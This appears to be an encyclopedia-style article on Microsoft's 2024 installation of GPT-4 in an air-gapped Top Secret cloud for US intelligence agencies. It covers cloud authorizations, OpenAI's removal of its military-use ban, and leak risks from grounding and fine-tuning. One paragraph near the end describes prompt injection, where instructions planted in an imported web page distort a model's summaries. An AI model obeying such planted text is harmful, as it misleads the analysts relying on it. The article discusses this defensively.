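# GPT-4 in Microsoft's air-gapped Top Secret cloud for US intelligence agencies

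## Classified clouds and the government's first access to GPT-4 (to the end of 2023)

On 7 May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had installed GPT-4 in a cloud for US intelligence agencies that has no connection to the internet. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, and its maker, OpenAI, was already selling access to the public through the paid version of ChatGPT. The news drew attention for two reasons. Intelligence officials had openly wanted such tools for their secret files but feared a leak, and a Microsoft executive told Bloomberg that no major model had run in such isolation before (Manson, *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, 2024).

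### Weights, prompts and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and software that computes with them. In training, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training text well, and the weights hold everything the model has learned. They are stored in files, and anyone with a copy of the files and enough suitable processors can run the model without connecting to the company that trained it.

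The text that a user sends is the prompt. The model computes its answer from the prompt and the weights together, and the weights are the same afterwards as before. A model that runs this way is static. Microsoft makes much the same point when it calls the models in its Azure OpenAI Service "stateless", meaning that no prompt or answer stays in the model. (Azure OpenAI Service is Microsoft's own hosted version of OpenAI's models, which it sells under its own terms.)

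In grounding, search software finds passages in the customer's documents that are relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can answer from them. This does not change the model's weights. The documents stay in the customer's storage, but the added passages go wherever the prompt is sent.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The customer uploads examples, usually pairs of prompts and good answers, and the service trains the model further on them. The resulting model retains some information from the examples and can sometimes reproduce them. Microsoft reserves it for the customer who supplied the data. The model and the examples stay in the cloud where the training took place until that customer deletes them.

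"Stateless" describes only the model. Other parts of a service may keep copies of prompts for reasons unrelated to training.

### Microsoft's four clouds

A cloud is a group of data centers whose computers customers rent over a network. Microsoft has four for US government work. The three that serve only the government have their own data centers, fiber and staff of US citizens, according to *Microsoft Goes Live with 'Top Secret' Azure Cloud for Feds* (Waters, 2021). The table draws mainly on Microsoft's published list of authorizations, last updated in October 2025.

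| Cloud | Data it may hold | Scheme | Who authorizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure (commercial) | Unclassified data; from the Pentagon, only data that needs no special controls | FedRAMP High; IL2 | FedRAMP's Joint Authorization Board; the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) |
| Azure Government | Sensitive unclassified data | FedRAMP High; IL4 and IL5 | Joint Authorization Board; DISA |
| Secret cloud | Data up to Secret | IL6; ICD 503 | DISA; officials of the intelligence agencies |
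| Top Secret cloud | Data up to Top Secret | ICD 503 | Officials of the intelligence agencies |

FedRAMP is the US government's common security review of cloud services for unclassified data, and High is its strictest baseline. The US Department of Defense (DoD) uses its own scale of Impact Levels (ILs). DISA, a DoD agency, grants cloud services a provisional authorization at a given level, so that DoD offices don't each have to do a full review. In its rules for cloud companies, DoD (2025) assigns IL4 to controlled unclassified information, which the government has to protect although it is not classified. IL5 adds unclassified national security systems, and IL6 covers classified data up to Secret. IL6 is the highest level, and DoD's companion guide for the offices that use these clouds leaves missions above Secret to other policies (DoD, 2025).

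Intelligence Community Directive 503 governs security authorizations for the Top Secret cloud. Its current text, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, signed by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in October 2024, defines authorizations as management decisions that "explicitly accept a defined level of risk". An authorizing official, who must be a government employee, makes a separate decision for each system, classification level and environment. The official must give reasons and may attach conditions. Agencies should reuse one another's security assessments where they can, because on a shared network the risk that one agency accepts affects all of them.

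ODNI's 2015 *Intelligence Community Information Technology Systems Security Risk Management* still applied in 2023 and in May 2024. It replaced the term "accreditation" with "authorization", but Microsoft and the press have kept using "accreditation" for the same thing.

A company can still install a service and switch it on before it is authorized. To a large extent it has to, since assessors need something to assess. Microsoft built its Top Secret cloud in this order. In December 2020, Microsoft's *The broadest range of cloud innovation across US Government data classifications* reported that the company had finished building the data centers and was still working with the government on accreditation. About eight months later, in August 2021, its *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions* announced that the cloud had been authorized under ICD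 503 and was opening with some 60 services.

When Microsoft describes a service as "deployed" or "live", it is reporting on its own work. That does not establish that an agency may put classified information into the service, and an authorization for the cloud as a whole does not necessarily cover every service in it. Microsoft publicly lists authorizations by service for its unclassified clouds and its Secret cloud. For the Top Secret cloud, it refers customers to their account representative, so outsiders can check little.

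### What "air-gapped" means here

An air gap separates a computer network from the internet and from all less trusted networks. In the simplest case, described in TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)*, the isolated machine has no wired or wireless link to any other, and people move data by copying it to a USB drive and carrying it across. Some engineers reserve the term for separation this strict. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, a message to a network security mailing list, argued that overcoming the separation should require physical manipulation.

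Microsoft uses the word "air-gapped" more loosely. Its two classified clouds are part of larger classified networks, which thousands of people can reach from their desks. At IL6, for example, the rules allow a cloud to connect only to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for Secret data, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. Files can also enter the Secret cloud without being carried in by hand. *Azure Data Transfer authorized for Azure Government Secret and generally available* (Foster, 2023) announced that the Pentagon had authorized a Microsoft service that lets users drag and drop files from Azure Government into the Secret cloud. The service filters the files' content and sends them through hardware that passes data one way only.

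A cloud that takes in data automatically hardly counts as air-gapped by Josefowitz's standard. For an agency afraid of leaks, however, what matters is that data moves only from the less secret network to the more secret one, so a model can be brought in without letting users' questions out.

### Following one query through the June 2023 service

Microsoft could put OpenAI's models in its own data centers because the deal between the two companies gave it a licence to OpenAI's models and products. It was also OpenAI's lead investor, with $13 billion invested according to GZERO Media. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced in April 2026, the licence runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft remains a major shareholder. Azure OpenAI Service runs separately from OpenAI's own services, and OpenAI does not receive customers' prompts. In 2023, OpenAI's usage policy, which covered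 its own services, still banned military use.

On 7 June 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2023), Microsoft opened Azure OpenAI Service to customers of Azure Government: federal, state and local agencies and their partners. They could use GPT-4, the older GPT-3 and a model for searching text by meaning, and they paid for what they used, as with any other Azure service, Route Fifty reported in *Microsoft Unveils OpenAI Service for Government Customers* (2023). The models stayed in the commercial cloud, and Microsoft built a relay to connect government customers to them. TechRadar, in *Microsoft has added ChatGPT into the secure US government Azure cloud*, wrongly described Microsoft as moving the models out of the commercial cloud.

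Microsoft suggested that federal agencies use the model to summarize field reports. An agency first needed subscriptions to both the commercial cloud and Azure Government. It applied for access to GPT-4 in the commercial cloud and set up an application next to its files in Azure Government. If an analyst asked for a summary of the week's reports, the application would put the request and the relevant passages into a prompt and send it to the commercial cloud. GPT-4 would generate the answer there, and it would return to the application by the same route.

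Two layers of encryption protected the text in transit. TLS, which also secures ordinary websites, covered the exchange between the application and the service. MACsec encrypted traffic on the links between pieces of network equipment, using 128-bit keys. Microsoft stressed that the traffic stayed on its own backbone of more than 250,000 kilometers of fiber and undersea cable and never entered the public internet. This gave real protection against eavesdroppers but much less isolation than an air gap, because Azure Government connected directly to the commercial network, which has routes to the internet.

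Microsoft gave two further assurances that need some qualification. One was that an agency's applications and data stayed in Azure Government and only queries left it. This is true, but a query grounded on the agency's data contains pieces of that data. In the same announcement, Microsoft "strongly" recommended grounding on trusted internal sources, so an agency that followed the advice would regularly send excerpts from its files to the commercial cloud.

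The other assurance, that queries "do not remain in the commercial environment", was not true by default. Three weeks later, *Microsoft Explains Azure OpenAI Servicing and Privacy* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2023) reported that the service ordinarily stored all prompts and answers for up to 30 days so that Microsoft could detect abuse. Microsoft employees could read those that its systems flagged. A customer could apply for an exemption, but only if it met extra criteria and attested to particular uses. Microsoft recommended that government customers apply so that no logs would exist in the commercial cloud. The assurance therefore held only for an agency that had applied, won approval and switched the logging off. The recommended application also covered changes to the content filters, which screen prompts and answers for harmful material.

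Microsoft was blunter about fine-tuning, telling agencies to use only prompts and not to fine-tune with controlled unclassified information. It gave no reason in the announcement, but the concern may have been data retention. With logging off, the commercial cloud doesn't keep prompts, but fine-tuning would have left the training examples there, along with model weights shaped by them.

Each agency also had to obtain its own authorizations for whatever it built, first an interim one for testing and then one for operation. Azure OpenAI Service, the commercial service at the other end of the relay, initially lacked FedRAMP High authorization. On 1 August 2023, almost two months after Azure Government customers gained access, Microsoft (2023) announced that the Joint Authorization Board had added the service to the commercial cloud's FedRAMP High authorization. From then on, agencies that needed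 FedRAMP High could also use the commercial service directly, without the relay.

Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, called the June service a good start but "hampered somewhat" by being in the commercial cloud, SiliconANGLE reported. Microsoft evidently saw the problem too, because during 2023 it promised a preview inside Azure Government for the first quarter of 2024. The Stack, in *Microsoft released an air-gapped LLM for spies*, later interpreted the Top Secret deployment as fulfilling that promise. But Azure Government is separate from the Top Secret cloud, and a model there still couldn't have been used with classified data.

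### Why Top Secret data needed a model inside

The intelligence agencies did not wait for Microsoft before starting to use the technology. In September 2023, *CIA Builds Own ChaptGPT Style AI Tool in Rivalry With China* (Martin and Manson, 2023) reported that the Central Intelligence Agency was about to roll out a ChatGPT-style tool for sifting public information and planned to share it with the other intelligence agencies. Randy Nixon, who ran the division responsible for the tool, spoke of having to find "the needles in the needle field". The Washington Examiner also carried his remark in *CIA experimenting with open-source chatbot for intelligence gathering*. The tool launched that year at unclassified levels, but according to Manson, the agencies wanted one that could handle far more sensitive data.

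The relay of June 2023 could not give intelligence agencies GPT-4 for classified work, even with stronger encryption. GPT-4 has to work on readable text, so the service would have had to decrypt each prompt in a commercial data center without clearance for classified data. The rules forbid this even one level below Top Secret, because Secret data requires dedicated infrastructure in facilities approved for classified information.

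If an analyst left classified documents out of a prompt, the model would answer from its training data alone, which is of little use to someone who wants a summary of intelligence reports. Even without the documents, the question itself may be secret, because asking about a particular engineer at a particular laboratory reveals that the agency is interested in that person.

The remaining option was to move the model into the more secret network. Its weights are files, so they can be copied in, but the network also needs processors to run them and whatever filters and search software the service requires. Every later update has to be brought in the same way.

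## OpenAI removes its ban on military use (January 2024)

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI rewrote its usage policy, the rules on what people may do with its own services. The rewrite removed an explicit ban on military use, but OpenAI did not point this out. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) says only that the rewrite made the rules clearer and added guidance for particular services. Within days, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* printed the old and new wording and the first objections to the change.

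### The old and new wording

OpenAI's old policy, as set out in the February copy of *Usage policies* (2023), banned fourteen kinds of use, from malware to political campaigning. One was activity with a "high risk of physical harm", which included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". Another was "high risk government decision-making". OpenAI could tell an offender to make changes, and could suspend or close the account for repeated or serious violations.

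OpenAI divided the prohibitions in its new policy into three lists: universal rules, rules for developers, and rules for the store where people offer their own versions of ChatGPT (Bai, 2024, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*). The universal rules begin by allowing people to use the services as they see fit if they obey the law and don't harm themselves or others, a passage The Independent quoted. OpenAI's examples of harm were developing or using weapons, injuring others, destroying property and breaching the security of a computer system without authorization.

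OpenAI widened the clause on weapons to cover using them as well as developing them. The old clause on physical harm ruled out activities with a high risk of harm, while the new one concerns harm itself. OpenAI removed "military and warfare" without replacing it. It still prohibited communications surveillance, according to a statement it gave The Washington Times (2024).

The table applies both texts to four tasks that an agency might give a model.

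| Task | Before 10 January 2024 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing intelligence reports | Banned for a military agency; unclear for a civilian one such as the CIA | Generally allowed; unclear if the summary feeds an attack or draws on intercepted messages |
| Writing code for a military logistics office | Banned on the plain wording | Allowed |
| Choosing targets for an attack | Banned | Banned on an ordinary reading, though OpenAI did not mention targeting |
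| Designing a weapon | Banned | Banned |

The old policy was less clear than its critics and defenders later suggested. It listed "military and warfare" under the heading on physical harm, so a generous reader could take the ban to cover only dangerous military activity and to allow uses such as writing logistics code. The policy did not name intelligence agencies, though its category on government decisions might have covered some of their work, depending on how an agency used the model's summaries.

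The new text would probably allow OpenAI to help Pentagon analysts interpret data or write code, according to reporting by The Information cited in Semafor's *OpenAI is working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity projects*. But Semafor also pointed to Ukraine, where software that analyzes large amounts of data has alerted artillery crews to nearby Russian targets and greatly sped up their fire. Summarizing incoming reports for such a system could count as either helping an analyst or helping to use a weapon, and OpenAI set no rule for how closely a task may be tied to an attack.

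The same difficulty arises with parts of weapons. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* (2026), Shoker asked whether a tool that turns spoken orders into digital commands counts as helping to build a weapon when it is part of a larger weapon system. Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on its military rules. She recalled that OpenAI prohibited all military use when she joined in 2021, and she described the 2024 replacement as "light on specifics, to put it mildly".

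### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, because ordinary users could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. Felix wrote that "Don't harm others" was broad but easily grasped, and that weapons and injury were clear examples. This explains the new format but hardly explains the deletion of "military and warfare", which is at least as easy to grasp as "harm" and added only three words to the policy.

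Felix said in a later email that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security uses that it saw as fitting its mission. The company cited its work on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. This work was for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to produce software that repairs security flaws automatically. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were also helping with the contest. OpenAI told The Washington Times that it had been unclear whether the old policy allowed such work, which might have counted as "military".

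Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, made much the same case at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 16 January. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024), she described the old rule as "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and said many people thought it excluded projects they considered worthwhile. Besides the DARPA work, OpenAI had held initial talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans. Makanju said the company still banned using its technology to develop weapons, destroy property or harm people.

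The old policy, as worded, did exclude the DARPA work, a defensive project that few people would object to. But an exception for cybersecurity and health care would have solved that problem. OpenAI instead removed the whole ban, which makes more sense if it wanted room for national security work it had not yet settled on. Felix came close to saying so when he said one goal of the update was "the ability to have these discussions". Shoker thinks that, at the leading AI companies in general, vague rules keep leaders' options open.

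Felix declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. He replied that OpenAI allowed nobody, including the military, to use its technology to develop or use weapons, injure others, destroy property or break into systems. This ruled out weapons design but left unclear whether the military could use the technology to plan an operation.

### What the critics said, and what OpenAI answered

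Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that OpenAI had replaced safety with legality. She had written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risk of military use. She told The Intercept that the old policy clearly ruled out weapons development and warfare, whereas the new one stressed flexibility and compliance with the law, and much of what armies do is lawful. Felix's statement partly answers her objection, because the ban on harm applies in addition to the law. A company that lawfully designs artillery shells would still break OpenAI's policy. But her objection holds for military tasks that the harm rule does not clearly cover. The old policy prohibited these outright, while under the new one little besides the law restricted them.

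Khlaaf also objected that the models were unfit for military work. Language models are biased and "hallucinate", which means they confidently state invented facts, and she expected their use in war to lead to imprecise operations and more civilian casualties. OpenAI's published replies did not address this objection. Khlaaf gave no measurements to support her forecast, but the Pentagon had similar doubts at the time. In November 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had said that most commercial systems were not yet mature enough to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

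Lucy Suchman, professor emerita of the anthropology of science and technology at Lancaster University, argued that by banning weapons but no longer banning warfare, OpenAI left itself free to support the systems around weapons, such as command and control. In her view, it would be "disingenuous" to contribute to those systems while claiming no part in the use of weapons, because the weapons do not work without them. OpenAI did not reply to this argument in January.

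Three months later, The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) described slides in which Microsoft suggested that the Pentagon use DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to create images for training battle management systems. Commanders use these systems to follow a battle and coordinate troops, artillery and air strikes. Asked about the slides, OpenAI's spokesperson Liz Bourgeous repeated the ban on developing or using weapons. She said OpenAI had taken no part in the presentation and knew of no such use of its models. She did not say whether the policy would have allowed such use. Suchman called the distinction between producing training data and fighting "spurious", since both contribute to preparing for war.

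Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, said the new language was vague and asked how OpenAI would enforce it. She also found the timing notable, given the use of AI in targeting in Gaza. OpenAI did not answer the question about enforcement, nor had it answered a similar question under the earlier, clearer rule. In March 2023, Phillip Chudoba, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes maps and satellite images for the military and spy agencies, said he expected tools like ChatGPT to help predict things his analysts might miss. For *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023), The Intercept asked OpenAI how it would apply its ban. A spokesperson sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further. Myers West was right that the new wording is harder to enforce, but there is little sign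 that OpenAI was ready to enforce the old wording against a government agency.

### Whether the ban ever covered Azure

All of this concerns OpenAI's own services, but the government's route to GPT-4 in 2023 was Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* recounts a March 2026 WIRED report, based on unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with that service in 2023, while OpenAI's ban was still in place. A Microsoft spokesperson told WIRED that the service was subject to Microsoft's terms but would not say exactly when the Pentagon gained access, so the account of the experiments depends on WIRED's sources alone.

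Calling this a "workaround" suggests that the Pentagon evaded a rule that applied to it. The one piece of evidence for that reading is that OpenAI said its old policy applied to "all users of OpenAI's models, tools, and services", and someone who uses GPT-4 through Azure is using an OpenAI model.

A company's policy binds a customer through a contract. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023) made the usage policies part of its agreement with anyone who used services from OpenAI or its affiliates. An agency that bought Azure OpenAI contracted instead with Microsoft, which offered the models under its own licence. OpenAI's stated penalty, closing the offender's account, would have little effect on a customer whose account was with Microsoft. The ban could still have applied to Azure customers if OpenAI had required Microsoft to pass it on, but Microsoft's account of its terms rules out such a requirement.

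Microsoft had already taken this position in April 2023, when a customer asked on its support forum whether all of OpenAI's usage policies applied to Azure OpenAI (Gulis, 2023, *Do all the OpenAI Usage Policies applicable for Azure OpenAI?*). A Microsoft moderator answered the same day that Azure OpenAI had its own usage policies and terms of service. Poulson reported in *'Your AI is Your Rifle'* that Microsoft employee Nehemiah Kuhns had presented the DALL-E slides at a Pentagon training seminar in Los Angeles on 17 October 2023, and described the talk as pitching violations of OpenAI's ban. Microsoft likewise told The Intercept that its own policies would govern any OpenAI tool the Pentagon used under a Microsoft contract. It also said that the idea in the slides was only a potential use, although the slides listed it among "common" ones, and that work on it had not begun.

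Microsoft could therefore have legally deployed GPT-4 in its Top Secret cloud in May 2024 even if OpenAI had kept its old policy. The rewrite did allow OpenAI to offer its services directly to the Pentagon for work within the new rules, and to discuss that work publicly. In April 2024, Bourgeous said that OpenAI had sold the Pentagon no tools and had no partnerships with defense agencies for ChatGPT or its programming interface. The change probably also spared OpenAI some embarrassment, since its website would otherwise still have ruled out "military and warfare" when its model went into a cloud for intelligence agencies and the military.

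### What Microsoft's terms restricted

Customers of the Azure service had to follow Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* and its general acceptable use policy, which bans unlawful use and violations of others' rights. The July 2024 version of the code does not mention the military or weapons. Microsoft barred state and local police in the United States from using the service for facial recognition, but it wrote no rule specific to the armed forces.

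Of the four sample tasks, the logistics code is clearly acceptable under this code of conduct. Choosing targets would fall under a rule against making decisions "without appropriate human oversight" if they could injure someone or affect their human rights, but that rule does not by itself forbid targeting. Microsoft also banned activities that "significantly harm other individuals, organizations, or society", which would cover targeting and weapons design if read literally. Microsoft is unlikely to read it that way, because it openly promotes military uses of its AI.

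Some of Microsoft's rules are hard to reconcile with intelligence work. Microsoft prohibited using someone's personal information for ongoing surveillance or persistent tracking without their valid consent, which an intelligence agency can hardly request from its targets. It also prohibited inferring someone's nationality or religion, and processing content that depicts an act of terrorism. If Microsoft enforced the last rule literally, summarizing a report on a bombing might break it. In 2025, Microsoft replaced this code with a broader one, which still has no clause on the military or weapons and still requires consent for ongoing surveillance.

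The most specific limit on what an agency could do with GPT-4 may have been the use it had requested and Microsoft had approved. Customers had to register and tell Microsoft what they wanted the service for, and the code forbade them to go beyond that use. Microsoft's *Describe Azure OpenAI's access and responsible AI policies* explains that they had to submit the registration form once to experiment and again before putting an application into production.

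## GPT-4 goes live in the Top Secret cloud (May 2024)

William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions and technologies, presented the isolated GPT-4 on 7 May 2024 at an AI exhibition in Washington. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and security think tank, hosted the event. Most public information about the system comes from what Chappell told three news outlets that week.

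Chappell is an electrical engineer and was a professor at Purdue University before he joined DARPA, according to IEEE's *William Chappell*. From June 2014 he ran DARPA's Microsystems Technology Office, where one of his aims was to get the Pentagon advanced electronics it could trust, according to his DARPA biography. He told Manson that the GPT-4 work was a passion project and that his team had not been sure how to do it when they started in 2022.

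The work took 18 months, so it began around November 2022, before OpenAI had released GPT-4 to the public. It included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. Manson did not report the machine's purpose, but The Stack took it to be the hardware that runs the model. The service went live on 2 May 2024, and Chappell said about 10,000 people could in theory access it. Microsoft had planned a preview for "select national security customers" in the summer of 2024, according to its *Delivering Cutting-Edge AI Solutions to US Government* (2023), so the launch was slightly ahead of schedule.

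"It is now deployed, it's live, it's answering questions," Chappell told Manson. But the intelligence agencies still had to test and authorize the service, and did not authorize it until January 2025. Microsoft was therefore about eight months early in saying that they could "now" safely use the technology on top-secret information.

Manson described GPT-4 as a tool for intelligence agencies, while DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) described it as one for the Pentagon. Both were right, because the Top Secret cloud serves both groups, which also overlap. Half of the 18 organizations in the US intelligence community, including the National Security Agency, belong to the Pentagon.

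### From a classified file to an answer

Microsoft disclosed little about the Top Secret version's internal workings. Because it is the same product as the commercial version, the general rules in Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* are a reasonable guide. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, German (2026) described how agencies connect commercial models to secret files.

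Suppose an informant in a Chinese weapons laboratory has sent several reports about a new missile, and a China analyst wants a summary. The agency first loads the reports into a library inside the Top Secret cloud. Software splits the reports into passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar numbers.

The analyst types a question into an application on the classified network. The application also turns the question into an embedding and finds the passages with the closest embeddings. A well-built application searches only documents that the analyst is allowed to read. The application then puts the question and the passages into one prompt and sends it to Azure OpenAI Service in the same cloud.

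Filters check the prompt for harmful content, GPT-4 computes an answer from the prompt and its weights, and filters check the answer before the analyst sees it. No step requires a connection to OpenAI or to Microsoft's commercial cloud.

| Item | Where it is | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The informant's reports | The agency's storage | Stay until the agency deletes them |
| Passages and embeddings | The agency's search index | Stay until the agency deletes them |
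| GPT-4's weights | The servers that run the model | Unchanged |
| Prompt and answer | The application and the service | The model keeps nothing; the application may keep a chat history and the service a log |

The log is the least certain entry because the Top Secret cloud may have no counterpart to the commercial cloud's 30-day log. In Azure Government, Microsoft had turned on only part of its abuse monitoring by February 2025 and made customers responsible for detecting misuse, according to its *Azure OpenAI Service and features in Azure Government*. In *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025), Microsoft promised that everything from prompts to core data sets stays within the Top Secret cloud, but did not mention logs. If Microsoft used the same approach there as in Azure Government, each agency monitors its own compliance with Microsoft's code of conduct.

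### A static model that agencies could fine-tune

Chappell told Manson that the model was static, meaning it could read files but not learn from them, which would keep it "clean" of secrets. Yet he told DefenseScoop that agencies could fine-tune it and add their own data.

These statements are compatible. Adding data can mean grounding, which does not change the model's weights. Fine-tuning does change weights, but only in a separate version of the model, and only if an agency chooses to run a training job. Microsoft noted this exception in its general documentation and repeated it for the Top Secret cloud in 2025. Analysts therefore cannot train the model just by using it.

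Some of the coverage was confused about why the model did not learn from its users. Nextgov/FCW's *Microsoft deploys air-gapped AI for classified defense, intelligence customers* (2024) reported that users could not train the model "because the model is air-gapped". An air gap does not prevent training, because the necessary data, processors and software can all be inside it. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Has a New Offline AI Service Designed for U.S. Spies* contrasted the model with most others, which supposedly learn from the files people upload. But GPT-4 did not do that in the commercial cloud either. A company may choose to collect its users' conversations and train a later model on them, but that training happens outside the chat. The ordinary product already had fixed weights, so Microsoft's new achievement was the isolation.

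It is less clear that any agency could fine-tune GPT-4 on secrets in May 2024. *Data Storage in Azure OpenAI Service* (Agustinmantaras, 2025) explained that fine-tuning requires the service to store the training files, and even in February 2025 the less restricted Azure Government had no Azure OpenAI features that stored customer data. In 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reported that models had until then read classified data but not been trained on it. Chappell was probably describing what the product could do in principle, though an agency could have fine-tuned a model without telling anyone.

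### Which leaks the design prevents

In the informant example, the air gap blocks a foreign hacker who has only an internet connection and keeps the analyst's question out of commercial data centers.

The fixed weights prevent a different leak. Suppose an Iraq analyst asks the same GPT-4 the next day to name American informants in China. The model cannot repeat the name from the China analyst's prompt, because it did not retain that prompt. Chappell told Manson that you don't want the model to learn from questions "and then somehow reveal that information".

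But suppose the agency's application searches one common library without checking who is asking. The Iraq analyst's question brings up the informant's report, and GPT-4 prints the name for someone who should not have it. This can happen without any data crossing the air gap or any change to the model's weights. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whose company prepares files for such systems, used a similar case in German's article to explain why agencies give each group of analysts its own library. However securely Microsoft runs the model, the agency and its contractors must separate the libraries correctly.

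Fine-tuning would make this harder to control. If the agency trained a version of GPT-4 on the informant's reports, the name could end up in the weights, where document access checks could not limit which users see it. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at OpenAI and Google, warned of the same problem when the Pentagon was planning to train models on classified data in 2026, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. An agency could train a separate model for each group with the same access, but that would be expensive and would lose much of the benefit of connecting information. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, described the choice to German as "kind of a Catch-22" because giving a model too much information is dangerous, but giving it too little leaves it unable to do its job.

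The design also does not stop the China analyst from writing down the name and selling it. Insiders were already a danger, but a tool that condenses hundreds of reports in a minute could let a disloyal employee collect more with less effort. An application can limit this by recording who asks for what, which gives an agency a reason to keep logs it might want to erase.

Hostile text can also come in with legitimate files. In *Large language models and intelligence analysis*, Adam C and Carter (2024) listed "prompt hacking", or tricking a model into producing wrong or malicious results, among the main security concerns. An opponent could plant instructions in a public web page in the hope that an agency imports it. The air gap would make it hard for the opponent to get anything back, but the analyst could still receive a distorted summary.

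Gizmodo connected the launch to a recent review by the Department of Homeland Security's Cyber Safety Review Board, which had blamed Microsoft for a breach that exposed senior officials' emails. The board found that Microsoft's security culture "requires an overhaul". That criticism applies only partly to the isolated GPT-4, since an air gap blocks attacks that need an internet connection. But the agencies still rely on Microsoft to write the cloud's software and supply updates, and any flaws in them would also enter the isolated cloud.

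### Whether it was the first

Manson cited a "senior executive" for the claim that no major language model had previously run fully separated from the internet. Chappell's own statements were narrower, covering only Microsoft and GPT-4. He told Manson it was "the first time we've ever had an isolated version", and told Nextgov/FCW that GPT-4 would be in an isolated environment for the first time. Nothing in the public record contradicts either statement.

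The broader claim would be false without the word "major", because Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 model in July 2023, and anyone with a suitable computer could then run it offline. Microsoft knew this, having put Llama 2 into Azure Government by October 2023. It also planned to offer open models in its classified clouds as early as the first quarter of 2024, ahead of GPT-4.

A commercial model had probably also reached a classified network. In 2023, Scale AI, a company that supplies data and software for AI, offered Donovan, an assistant for searching and summarizing military reports. An early product page listed the Secret-level network SIPRNet as one place where Donovan was available, and named Command, a model by the Canadian company Cohere, as its language model. The page is an advertisement and does not prove that Command was answering questions on SIPRNet at the time,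 but it makes it hard to claim that Microsoft was the first to run a serious language model away from the internet.

The claim is plausible if "major" means one of the best models in 2024. GPT-4 was stronger than Llama 2 or Command, and OpenAI did not publish its weights, so only a company with a licence could install it in a closed network. Rivals soon offered similar services. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that by November 2024, officials were using Meta's newer Llama 3 on classified networks, in a version Scale AI had adapted for military work.

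### The race and the doubts

Sheetal Patel, the CIA's assistant director for the Transnational and Technology Mission Center, had argued for speed a month before the launch. "There is a race to get generative AI onto intelligence data," she told a security conference at Vanderbilt University, Manson reported. She said the first country to use the technology for its intelligence would win, and she wanted that to be the United States. Her wording fits what Microsoft did, which was to bring the model to the data, though The Stack wondered whether she had meant getting the data onto the AI.

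In the quoted remarks, Patel does not explain why being first would be decisive. Speed helps an agency that collects more than its staff can read, and a rival that reads faster may act sooner. But an agency also loses if it acts quickly on a wrong summary. Her British colleagues were much less enthusiastic on this point.

Adam C, whose surname is not public, was chief data scientist at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In April 2024 he called language models "a really sketchy technology" for analysts, who have a profound duty to be right. The Stack took the remark from posts by Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, about a talk at the Alan Turing Institute. Adam C also said that supposed examples of the models reasoning kept turning out to be memorization, and he doubted that people would still be discussing them in two to four years.

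That forecast was wrong. Two years later, according to German, more than a million people had used the Pentagon's own chatbot platform for unclassified work. The claim about memorization no longer holds either, because newer models solve problems whose solutions were not in their training text. His worry about errors has held up better, because a model that is sometimes wrong can still mislead an analyst who doesn't notice the error.

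Adam C and Richard Carter, a researcher at the institute, had set out that worry more fully in January 2024. They wrote that models produce convincing but false answers, which a user who has less knowledge than the model may believe. They compared a model that drafts intelligence reports to "an extremely junior analyst" whose work needs supervision and heavy revision. In *Intelligence and Technology*, published in the CIA's own journal, Gleeson (2023) had also raised doubts, writing that chatbots mimic human intelligence without understanding their data.

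None of these writers opposed using AI in intelligence work. Adam C and Carter expected models to help with proofreading, code and searching large collections, and even in his April talk Adam C called AI "an incredibly valuable back-end analytic capability". Chappell had similar expectations, telling Nextgov/FCW that the "more mundane use cases" would be huge. Using AI to draft memos is also a safer way to start than using it to judge informants.

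Isolating GPT-4 from the internet does not prevent false answers. In an example from German's article, an analyst asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. If the newest report in the library is a week old, GPT-4 may give last week's number as today's. It can also misread a current report. Microsoft's filters look for harmful content, which does not include a wrong ship count.

Grounding the model's answers in a library of documents helps more. Adam C and Carter wanted models that cite verifiable sources and take in new information quickly, but a trained model's knowledge stops at the date of its training. Microsoft presented fixed weights as protection for secrets, but they also leave that knowledge unchanged until someone installs a new version. A library that the agency updates daily largely solves this problem, and an application can show the passages behind each answer,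 though the analyst still has to open them.

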